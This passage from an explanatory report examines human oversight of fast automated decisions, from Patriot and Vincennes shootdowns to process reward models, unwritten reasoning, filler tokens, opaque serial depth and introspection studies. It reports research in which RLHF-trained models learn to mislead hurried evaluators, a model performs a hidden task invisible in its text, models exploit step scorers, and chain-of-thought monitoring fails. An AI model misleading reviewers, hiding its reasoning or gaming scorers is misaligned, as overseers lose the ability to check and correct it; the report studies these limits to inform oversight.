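This precaution failed in the second case. Interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing several units ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that the officer only meant to prepare for a possible shot. But the units were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile, found the F-18 and destroyed it. The officer had enough time to give an order, but either didn't know or forgot what it would do.

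John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, was not surprised. He had warned about the use of automatic mode in a 1992 paper. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if a person is at the controls.

The Army had trained operators to trust the software, which suited an attack by many missiles. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles in 30 days, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a very low error rate could lead to a tragedy. Patriot also engaged two friendly aircraft, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory therefore calculates that 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements were attacks on friendly forces.

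Switching off the automation would also have been risky. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had destroyed eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and none of them hurt anyone. The panel recommended giving operators more control, improving the identification of friendly aircraft, and improving the links between units.

Human control of every shot did not prevent an earlier disaster. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The captain had just under four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. Crew members told him that it was descending towards the ship, but the Navy's inquiry found that the ship's combat system had recorded it climbing.

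*Machine Failing* (2024) includes both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns among accidents to which flaws in software development and procurement contributed, so panic alone does not explain them. A correct reading is little use to people under fire if the system makes it hard to find or easy to misread. The Patriot crews accepted a false classification from their machine, while the crew of the Vincennes missed a true reading from theirs. Telling people to trust machines more, or less, would therefore have helped in one case and done harm in the other.

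### Could the overseer rely on intuition?

An experienced overseer might not need a full check. Like the officer in the house with the basement fire, an analyst who had watched the defence agent for years might sense, without knowing why, that an isolation was a mistake. Her hunches would deserve trust only if the agent's mistakes had recognisable signs and she had plenty of practice with clear feedback.

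An analyst gets less practice at recognizing mistakes as the agent improves. In the simulation of automated isolation, two of the 16 daily actions hit innocent targets. An analyst who reviewed every action would see 500 mistakes in a year of 250 working days, which may be enough to learn from. If the agent improved until only one isolation in 1,000 was wrong, she would see four. The company might also replace the model before she saw a fifth, and the new model's mistakes might look different.

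Stepping in can also prevent a person from learning whether it was necessary. A driver who brakes early never learns whether the automation would have braked in time. But if the analyst stops the agent from deleting a file, investigators can examine the file and tell her whether she was right. Her employer could therefore improve her judgement by investigating the actions she blocks as well as the ones she allows.

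Meanwhile, an analyst who stops investigating alerts herself could plausibly become worse at recognising when the agent has misread one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study suggests that the doctors lost skill but doesn't prove it, because the two periods involved different patients and other changes may have contributed to the drop.

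More troublingly, a model may learn to defeat quick judgements. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. They compared answers from before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people are likely to approve of. People accepted the trained model's wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. The training made the model better at convincing people it was right without making it better at the tasks.

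People normally take a coherent argument or tidy code as a sign of quality, and often it is. Once training rewards a model for producing those signs, they become weaker evidence that the answer is correct. Experience with the old model would then make a reviewer more confident but no more accurate. This risk is greatest when the model is trained to win the approval of hurried people. It is smaller for the defence agent, whose training labels come from investigations.

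These results may underestimate what people could learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers should test whether people get better at working with an AI system when they have the chance to learn. Skitka's students, for example, had only two five-minute practice runs. Someone who learned the result of every decision over several months might do much better, if the system made enough mistakes and kept making the same kinds.

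### Alarms, drills and delays

Engineers who design systems for human supervision can reply that these failures reflect poor design more than human limits. The Patriot crews had misleading displays and too little training, and a reviewer with 20 seconds per case has an unreasonable workload. Hawley partly agrees but doubts that better design is enough. After 35 years with Patriot, he thinks people are very poor at staying vigilant and that it may be unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

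Better alarms help people notice a problem sooner. In the driving studies, people took over about 1.4 seconds sooner when a warning used sound or vibration than when it was only visual, though this comparison rests on few studies. An alarm for the defence agent would also have to distinguish wrong isolations from correct ones. Suppose it catches 90% of the wrong ones and goes off by mistake for 5% of the correct ones. In 1,000 isolations with the simulated error rate of one in eight, it would go off 156 times, and 72% of those alarms would flag real mistakes. If only one of the 1,000 were wrong, it would go off about 51 times for at most one real mistake, and the analyst would probably learn to ignore it. Alarms therefore work best when mistakes are fairly common or have a very distinctive sign.

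Drills can provide practice and feedback when real mistakes are too rare to do so. A company could slip fake errors into the analyst's queue and tell her straight away whether she had caught them. After 2003 the Army began training Patriot crews on incidents like the two shootdowns and teaching them to question the system's classifications, although Hawley notes that it did not make the training much longer. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans with Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* likewise recommends that people prepare routines before they need them. Such training works best for failures that somebody has foreseen.

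The most direct remedy is to slow the machine down. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes a default delay of at least five seconds before lethal decisions by military AI, with exceptions for cases such as incoming projectiles. Five seconds gives an operator time to cancel an attack they already have reason to doubt, but not to investigate one, since a person can read only about 20 words in that time.

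Delay can also be dangerous when the threat is fast. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot units to get authorisation for each shot. Hawley says that this is often too slow against ballistic missiles and effectively removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The defence agent has the same problem, because the fastest recorded intruder moved to a second computer in 27 seconds and a proper check takes 11.5 minutes. But deleting a file is rarely that urgent once the computer is offline. The company can let the agent isolate the computer immediately but make it wait before deleting anything, because deletion can't be undone.

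### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

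Article 14 sets no minimum time for human oversight. It requires measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and leaves the provider to work out whether an overseer would have seconds or hours.

The requirement does not apply yet. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

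Even then, Article 14 will not cover some of the fastest systems. The Act exempts military systems such as Patriot, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that AI agents don't automatically count as high-risk. The network-defence agent may not count either, because the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the oversight rules ill-suited to agents meant to work largely without people.

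Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. If an employer blamed an analyst for not preventing the defence agent's first wrong isolation, the employer would be expecting her to investigate an alert in 300 milliseconds.

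## What can process supervision check when no reasoning is written?

Developers have far more time during training than an overseer has while the agent is acting. They can spend a week on one of the defence agent's practice cases. If a model writes down its steps, they can use process supervision to reward good reasoning as well as good verdicts.

### How a process reward model works

A model in training writes far more steps than people can grade, so developers have people grade a sample. They then train a second model, the *process reward model*, to predict the grades.

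*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential version of process supervision. The OpenAI researchers first trained a language model to write solutions to maths problems with one step per line. People then marked each line as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Using only the marks up to the first incorrect line, the researchers trained a process reward model to predict, at the end of each line, what mark a person would give it.

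To score a whole solution, it multiplies its probabilities that each of the *n* lines is correct:

Score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

One problem in the paper asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. Here are a correct solution and a flawed one, with invented probabilities:

| Line | Correct solution | Probability | Flawed solution | Probability |
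|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Numerator *x*, denominator 3*x* − 7 | 0.99 | Numerator *x*, denominator 3*x* − 7 | 0.99 |
| 2 | *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5 | 0.99 | *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 5*x* = 2(3*x* − 7) | 0.98 | 5*x* = 2(3*x* − 7) | 0.98 |
| 4 | 5*x* = 6*x* − 14 | 0.98 | 5*x* = 6*x* − 7 | 0.05 |
| 5 | *x* = 14 | 0.97 | *x* = 7 | 0.50 |
| Score | | 0.91 | | 0.02 |

The flawed solution fails to multiply the 7 by 2 in line 4. Its last line follows from that mistake, and the model never learned to score lines after a mistake, so the last line's 0.50 means little. The low probability for line 4 is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

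A check of the final answer would also have rejected 7. But if a second slip had turned the 7 into 14, that check would have accepted the solution.

Developers can use the scores to pick the best of many solutions or as rewards in reinforcement learning. The process reward model itself evaluates quickly and without written reasoning, scoring every line of a solution in a single forward pass.

### What checking the steps achieved

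Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already compared process and outcome supervision on grade-school word problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They found that the choice made little difference to the final answers. A model trained to imitate people's worked solutions got 22.3% of the answers wrong, and one trained on final answers alone got 23.5% wrong.

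The choice seemed to matter more for the reasoning. When training rewarded only the final answer, at least 12.4% of the solutions with correct answers still contained a mistake. The best process-based method reduced this to 3.8%. The raters often disagreed, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction. The figures would be 2.1% and 0.5% if only the mistakes that both raters saw were counted, and 22.8% and 7.1% if those that either saw were counted.

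The researchers also trained a reward model only on whether each solution reached the right answer. To their surprise, its predictions agreed more closely with human labels for the steps than with the answer labels it was trained on. In simple arithmetic, checking whether the steps make sense is probably the easiest way to predict whether the answer will be right. So outcome supervision can teach a reward model something about good reasoning, but this model could learn it only because the solutions included written steps.

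Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and much more feedback, about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions. Their process reward model chose among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem and picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions to each, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time. The figure was 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

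The two reward models were trained on different solutions, which makes this comparison uneven. To correct for this, the researchers ran a smaller comparison that trained every reward model on the same solutions and used the large process reward model in place of human markers, and process supervision again did better.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the announcement of this work, says that process supervision also benefits alignment by directly training a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions in this way. They used the scores only to choose among its finished solutions, so the experiment shows that training on step marks produces a better judge of solutions, but not how a model would reason after being rewarded by that judge.

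### Cheaper marks

Human marks are expensive, and later researchers mostly replaced them with automated ones. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common method, in which a model completes the same partial solution many times and the latest step is marked by how often the final answer is correct. If nine of ten attempts succeed when continuing from line 3 of the flawed solution above, but only one of ten succeeds from line 4, line 4 probably contains the error. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) used automated labelling to produce 1.5 million marks from 12,000 problems.

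Marks made this way are given to steps but based on outcomes, so a wrong step gets a good mark if the model usually recovers from it. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites evidence that asking a language model to judge the steps gives better marks. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), some newer process reward models also write a reason before each mark, which people can use to check the reward model's judgment.

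Automated checkers also have flaws. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on step scores can learn to exploit the scorer's errors without reasoning any better. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that process reward models typically did badly on maths problems harder than those in the two standard collections.

The method is also harder to apply outside maths. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that when an AI agent takes a series of actions, it is often unclear whether a given action was correct, so researchers estimate this from the eventual outcome. Process supervision of agents therefore relies on outcomes even when every step is visible.

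### When there is only one line

The network-defence agent writes one line, its verdict, so *n* = 1 and the score is *p*₁, the probability that the verdict is correct. An outcome reward model estimates the same probability.

Lightman and colleagues explain that process and outcome supervision give the same information about a correct solution, namely that nothing went wrong. For an incorrect solution, process supervision also gives the location of the first mistake. If that mistake is equally likely to be in any of *n* lines, its location provides log₂ *n* bits of information, which is 3 bits for an eight-line solution and none for a one-line solution. An agent's verdict with no written reasoning is like a one-line solution, so developers who label it more carefully are still doing outcome supervision.

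Even a model that writes several lines of reasoning may leave some of it out. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed one sentence at a time from models' written reasoning to see whether the answer depended on it. In most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason, 74–88% were necessary on five of six tasks. The tasks included grade-school maths and judging whether a film review is positive, which many models can do without writing anything, so the low figures may be due more to easy questions than to how models reason in general.

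Stronger models may write down fewer of their reasoning steps. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to resolve elementary steps internally and write only the crucial ones. OpenAI hides the model's reasoning, so the researchers had to get the model to write out its steps another way, and those steps may differ from the hidden ones. If the researchers are right, a process reward model would be scoring a summary that omits the easy steps.

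### How much fits into one pass

A commercial model called Jev resembles the defence agent. It reads a situation, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option after one forward pass, in about 0.2 seconds. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 738 questions with fixed options, such as what a customer is asking a bank about or how a company policy applies to a case, and sorts them by whether another model, Qwen3.8-27B, could answer them in one pass.

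Jev got 97.5% of the one-pass questions right but only 74% of those that needed reasoning. The 74% is approximate because that group had only 92 questions. Jev's accuracy also fell as Qwen needed more written reasoning, from 99% on questions that took Qwen fewer than 250 tokens to 50% on those that took more than 4,000. Qwen stayed above 94% throughout when it could reason in writing, although the researchers had dropped the questions it usually got wrong.

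In a second test, Jev read logs of employees joining and leaving projects. It never failed when asked what had happened to someone on a given day. When asked which projects the person belonged to at the end, it made mistakes once the answer depended on two entries. When the answer depended on 16, its accuracy was between 53% and 80%, depending on the length of the log. A defence agent faces much the same problem when it has to recognise a suspicious sequence of events, none of which is suspicious alone.

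Researchers who measure unwritten reasoning have to stop the model from writing its reasoning out, and asking it to skip its working may not be enough. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) therefore compares asking with forcing, in which the researchers write the beginning of the model's answer and usually cut the answer off after 16 tokens.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, also required immediate answers to 907 mostly easy problems from school maths competitions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them under this condition and 90.6% when it could write up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

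Such results are easier to picture as a *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. Researchers fit a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person would need to solve the problem, *h* is the horizon and *k* is how sharply success falls as problems get longer. With a horizon of three minutes and *k* = 1, the model would solve 75% of one-minute problems, 50% of three-minute problems and 20% of twelve-minute problems.

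Greenblatt's data uses estimated rather than measured human solving times. Opus 4.5 estimated how long each problem would take a typical student who had qualified for the AIME, a selective American maths contest. When the model saw each problem five times before answering, it solved about half of those it had rated at three to four minutes. One of these was to count the ways police could handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The model correctly answered 105, which is 7 × 5 × 3, without writing any steps.

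*Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea on a much larger scale, testing 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. It put the best model's 50% horizon without written reasoning at about three minutes.

The three-minute horizon shows that an answer without written steps can replace several minutes of a skilled person's deliberation, and a reviewer can see none of the work behind it. Analysts take 11.5 minutes to check an alert, but this doesn't mean the agent's job is nearly four times too long for it. The analysts' time includes looking things up and being interrupted, and a model that is good at competition maths may be much better or worse at reading network traffic.

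Models can also do a growing amount of reasoning without writing it down. In Greenblatt's tests, GPT-3.5 was right 7% of the time on calculations with five to seven nested operations, and GPT-5.2 was right 25% of the time. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was right 99.8% of the time on similar calculations. The researchers could not write the start of GPT-5.5's answers for it, which may have skewed the sample of answers they counted, but the jump is large. As models get better at working without written steps, developers will have fewer steps to supervise.

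### Counting to a hundred

Some models answer better if they first process meaningless text. Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after each competition problem, and Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem helped about as much. Either gain was equivalent to lengthening the model's time horizon by about a third.

Researchers call such text *filler tokens*. The filler is the same for every problem, so it contains no information about the answer. But the model still runs each token through all its layers, and it can use that computation to work on the problem.

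Baherwani and colleagues tried this on 13 models. With the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, Opus 4.5 improved from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying four-digit numbers and from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested calculations. Several other models gained little or nothing. Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on the nested calculations, but the researchers couldn't write the start of its answers either, so the gain may be partly an artefact.

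They also gave Opus 4.5 a hidden task, which was to reply "N/A" whenever the product of the two numbers was odd. It did so for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with filler, while its multiplication stayed as accurate as before. The task is trivial for a person, since a product is odd only when both numbers are, and filler made no significant difference on two harder versions. Still, the model did some extra work for a second purpose that was not visible in the text.

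Filler can help a model without giving it room to work on the question. In one multiplication test with another model, the benefit remained when researchers blocked the filler positions from receiving any information about the question. Training that model to use filler produced no lasting benefit.

Filler, such as counting, is arguably worse for process supervision than no written reasoning. A process reward model could score every line of the count as correct, because 57 does come after 56, whether the final answer was right or wrong.

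### Why long reasoning still needs text

Filler lets a model do more work in parallel but hardly any more consecutive steps. Most language models are *transformers*, in which information moves up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and reads it on the next pass. The model must therefore write some text partway through any calculation that has more consecutive steps than the stack can hold.

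Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned this argument into a measurement in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of operations a model can carry out between two points that people can read. To calculate it, they break the network's arithmetic into simple operations with at most two inputs, such as adding two numbers, and count how many must run one after another.

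Adding eight numbers, for example, takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because four pairs can be added at the same time, then the four sums in two pairs, then the last two sums. In general, adding *n* numbers has a depth of log₂ *n*, rounded up.

This method gives a maximum depth of 11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T* for the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. The maximum is 11,662 for the longest text the model accepts. The smallest model's maximum is 4,490. Doubling the text raises the largest model's maximum by only 20 operations, less than 0.2%, so a hundred filler tokens barely change how many operations it can perform in sequence.

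These figures are upper bounds. Someone might find a shorter chain that does the same computation, and the model may not use all the depth it has. We also can't convert 11,662 small operations into minutes of human thought.

Everything depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set a more specific standard. A model's tokens count only if it first learned to produce them by imitating material that people can understand, such as text or code. Developers must not have added new symbols without a human meaning, or trained the model to use ordinary words as a code for its internal states. For a standard transformer, their measure is roughly:

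Depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

*L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers represent each token, *S* is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with *L* = 60, *d* = 4,096 and *S* = 131,072 has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling *L* doubles the depth, while doubling *d* adds only 240.

No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on this measure. But a company could build a model that passes its internal numbers directly to the next forward pass instead of writing words. If the 60-layer model did this 1,000 times in a row, its depth would be 4.92 million. Current designs need written reasoning, but developers could switch to designs that don't in order to make models faster or more capable.

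Frontier models may already be getting deeper. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. They don't know why, but think a deeper design may have contributed.

Low depth doesn't guarantee that the text is informative. Sheffield and colleagues' measure counts reasoning as readable even if it turns into gibberish during training, because they wanted companies to be able to calculate the measure before training a model. Monitoring can also fail when the model needs its written reasoning, as Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*.

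The depth argument is a good reason to expect that an agent planning a long and complicated attack would have to write some of the plan down. But the network-defence agent may not have to write anything down, because its whole decision fits into one pass or a few.

### Teaching a fast model what a slow one concluded

Developers might work around the lack of written reasoning by supervising a slow model and then training a fast one to reproduce its conclusions. Suppose a slow model investigates 1,000 recorded alerts in writing and reaches the right verdict on 950. Reviewers check its steps, find a fault in 40 of the 50 wrong investigations, and discard those 40. The fast defence agent then learns from the remaining 960 verdicts, ten of which are wrong, so the error rate in its training labels falls from 5% to about 1%.

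The slow model can also investigate computers that nobody suspects, so fewer missed intruders would be labelled as harmless. This improvement in the labels would come from process supervision.

But the agent never learns the reasons, because its training rewards only the verdict. Suppose the slow model treats a night-time login from abroad as an intrusion only after checking that the employee isn't travelling. If hardly anyone travelled during the months the alerts come from, the agent can match nearly every verdict by treating all such logins as intrusions. Although the reviewers approved a sound argument, the agent would have learned a cruder rule that raises false alarms when many employees travel, such as during an overseas conference.

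There is evidence that a model can still reach correct answers without writing out the steps. Baherwani and colleagues describe an experiment by Deng and colleagues (2024), who gradually removed the written steps from a model's training examples until it went straight from question to answer. It still solved more than half of a set of grade-school word problems. The model may have learned to carry out the steps internally, or it may have found other ways to reach many of the answers, and we can't tell which from its accuracy alone. Measuring opaque serial depth wouldn't detect the change either. As Sheffield and colleagues point out, folding several steps into one pass doesn't make the pass any deeper, so a developer could remove every readable step without changing the measure.

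The chess network that learned from Stockfish is more impressive because it played well in positions it had never seen. But it learned only what the labels recorded, which did not include how many moves a forced checkmate would take.

Yang and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested whether skill at slow reasoning carries over to fast decisions. They trained fast decision models from two starting points, a plain language model and a version of it that had already learned to reason in writing. On the real questions, the smaller pair did not differ meaningfully, scoring 87.2% and 87.4%. On the project logs, the model with the reasoning background did worse, scoring 50% against 70%. The researchers conclude that a model draws on reasoning training only when it writes. They didn't train the fast models on a slow model's answers to these questions, and they leave open whether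 that would help.

A developer can test whether a reason has carried over by changing only the fact it depends on. If the agent has learned the slow model's reason, its verdict on a foreign login should change when the records show that the employee is travelling. The test cases need to be as messy as the real ones. Jev was 100% accurate at working out the result of 16 project changes when the log contained only one employee's entries, but 61% accurate when other employees' entries surrounded them, so testing only on tidy logs would have missed this weakness.

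People go through a similar change when practice turns deliberate rules into recognition. A trainee analyst works through a checklist for every alert while a senior colleague corrects her steps. A few years later she recognises most alerts at a glance. Nobody checked how she does this, and she may rely on cues that were never on the checklist, so the human case doesn't prove that approved reasons survive this change either. Her advantage is that she can still slow down and go through the checklist when an alert looks odd, as the surgeons did when an operation became difficult.

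A fast model can do this only if it has a slower model to turn to and can identify which questions to hand over. Yang and colleagues let Jev hand questions to a stronger model, but it handed over only three of the 40 it would otherwise have got wrong. In one of the open models patterned on Jev, training raised the share of such questions handed over from 23% to 47%. Handing over every question on which the model's confidence fell below a threshold worked slightly better, but setting the threshold well required labelled examples of the same kind of question, which a company is least likely to have for unfamiliar cases.

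Yang and colleagues recommend dividing the work differently, with a slow model assessing the situation and checking its assessment in advance, and a fast model using that assessment to choose. For the defence agent, the slow model might keep a running note of which employees are travelling and which servers engineers are repairing. Process supervision could then examine the reasoning behind the note, because the slow model has time to write that reasoning down.

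This approach is weakest when the note goes out of date. When the researchers gave Jev a summary that left out the latest change, it repeated the outdated answer in 61% to 100% of the cases where that answer was an option, even though its log showed the change. Its confidence was almost no help in detecting the error. Qwen rejected 95% of such summaries by reasoning in writing, but this took time. If an engineer starts work on a server a minute after the last update, the agent may cut her off because of a note in which every step was correct when the slow model wrote it.

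## Can the reasons for a fast decision be recovered?

Suppose the company makes the network-defence agent write a reason after each isolation. The agent cuts off a computer in the sales department and adds, "Night-time login from abroad." This could be a plausible story that had nothing to do with the decision. It could also name a cue that affected the decision, in which case the agent would have left the computer alone if the login had been local. Even then, the analyst wouldn't know the mechanism, the internal steps that led the agent from the login to its decision.

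If she believes a false explanation, she may tell the agent to ignore logins from the salesman's hotel, which would leave the real fault in place.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

People also give reasons that had nothing to do with their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when interviewers asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when interviewers suggested it.

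The stockings were identical, so something trivial had to decide the choice. But people also overlooked influences that they remembered well. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. The pairs raised the share of students who gave a related answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

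Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their decisions by judging what probably caused them, much as an outsider would. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and reported how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect someone's ratings.

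For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects, but the outsiders' guesses did just as well, at 0.98. For the other three qualities, the readers' reports were very inaccurate, with correlations between −0.31 and 0.14, and the outsiders did no better or worse. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of self-knowledge, in which a person's report must be more accurate than an observer's guess.

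The researchers picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in general. Some of the passers-by may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have sounded silly. Because most of the studies compared groups, they couldn't establish which individuals had given a false reason.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether individuals would notice being asked to explain a choice they hadn't made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than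 26% including those they mentioned afterwards.

The explanations for the swapped faces were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some mentioned a feature that only the wrong face had, which couldn't have been the original reason. Others matched only the face the person had really chosen, which suggests that traces of the real choice sometimes survive. People who could take as long as they liked noticed more swaps than those who had two or five seconds, but still missed most of them. When the same research group swapped jams people had just tasted and teas they had just smelled, people noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

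Little depended on the choices in this experiment, and a fire commander would surely notice if he were asked about a different fire from the one he fought. But the experiment shows that a specific, confident reason can be false, and that listeners can't tell from how the reason sounds.

### What people can report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that researchers had been asking the wrong questions. In their model, people can report what they are paying attention to, both at the time and shortly afterwards. People have to infer an answer if a researcher asks too late or asks about something they never paid attention to. In one study that Nisbett and Wilson discussed, researchers asked participants why they had accepted more electric shock than average. The participants could only guess, because they had never compared themselves with the others.

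Reports can be very accurate when people give them during the task. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated on each trial the rule they were following. They put the card where they had said they would in all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

The two sides also disagree about how to read a 1931 experiment on insight, in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold both at once. One solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Nisbett and Wilson doubted even the reports that did mention it, because people who had also seen a useless hint credited that one instead. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that everyone who described reaching the solution in steps had mentioned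 the hint, while those who left it out had experienced the solution as arriving all at once.

This defence of verbal reports is little help with fast decisions. Ericsson and Simon accept that immediate recognition leaves no intermediate steps to report, and that practice can remove steps that people could once describe. In one of the word-learning experiments they cite, people who practised a list for ten extra trials reported fewer of the associations that had helped them learn it. So if a commander has seen hundreds of fires and knows at once what to do, both sides would expect him to struggle to explain his decision.

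People can know a lot about how they make slower choices. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices, much as a lens-model study fits a formula to an analyst's scores. In the two studies of homes, the reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average. When 147 decision scientists tried to predict the correlation, their average guess was 0.44.

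Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's test, showing each person's choices to an observer and paying the observers for accuracy. In the first study of homes, the observers' average correlation was about 0.63, compared with 0.80 for the choosers. For a choice between films, it was about 0.32, compared with 0.57. So the choosers knew something about their own decisions that the observers couldn't work out from the choices.

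This is strong evidence against the idea that people are always unaware of their own reasons, but the task made reporting easy. The screen listed the attributes, and participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. The officer in the house with the basement fire had no list showing that heat, noise and the effect of water were the attributes to consider.

### How to interview an expert

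Researchers in naturalistic decision making avoid relying on the question "why". Their best-known interview technique, the *critical decision method*, grew out of the fireground interviews. As in those interviews, the interviewer takes the expert through one incident several times, first getting the story, then building a timeline, and then asking what the expert saw, heard and expected at each point. Finally, the interviewer changes the facts, asking, for example, whether a nurse would still have called the doctor if the baby's colour had been normal, or what a new nurse might have missed.

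Most of these questions ask what she noticed, which she may remember, and the researcher works out what probably drove her decision. Kahneman and Klein accept that experts can't be expected to explain their decisions accurately, and say the interviews can be used to infer how the experts decided. The repetition also helps people remember. Klein and colleagues had fire officers recount events from different points in time, a technique other researchers had found useful with eyewitnesses.

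The method still breaks Ericsson and Simon's rule about asking promptly, since some of the fires had happened years earlier. Its "what if" questions are another weakness, because the nurse can only imagine what she would have done if the baby's colour had been normal, and nobody can rerun that night to check.

Even so, the neonatal nurses whom Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed in 1993 gave answers that are hard to dismiss as plausible stories. They named signs of infection that were new to the medical literature or the opposite of those in adults. If they had been guessing, they would probably have named the signs in their textbooks.

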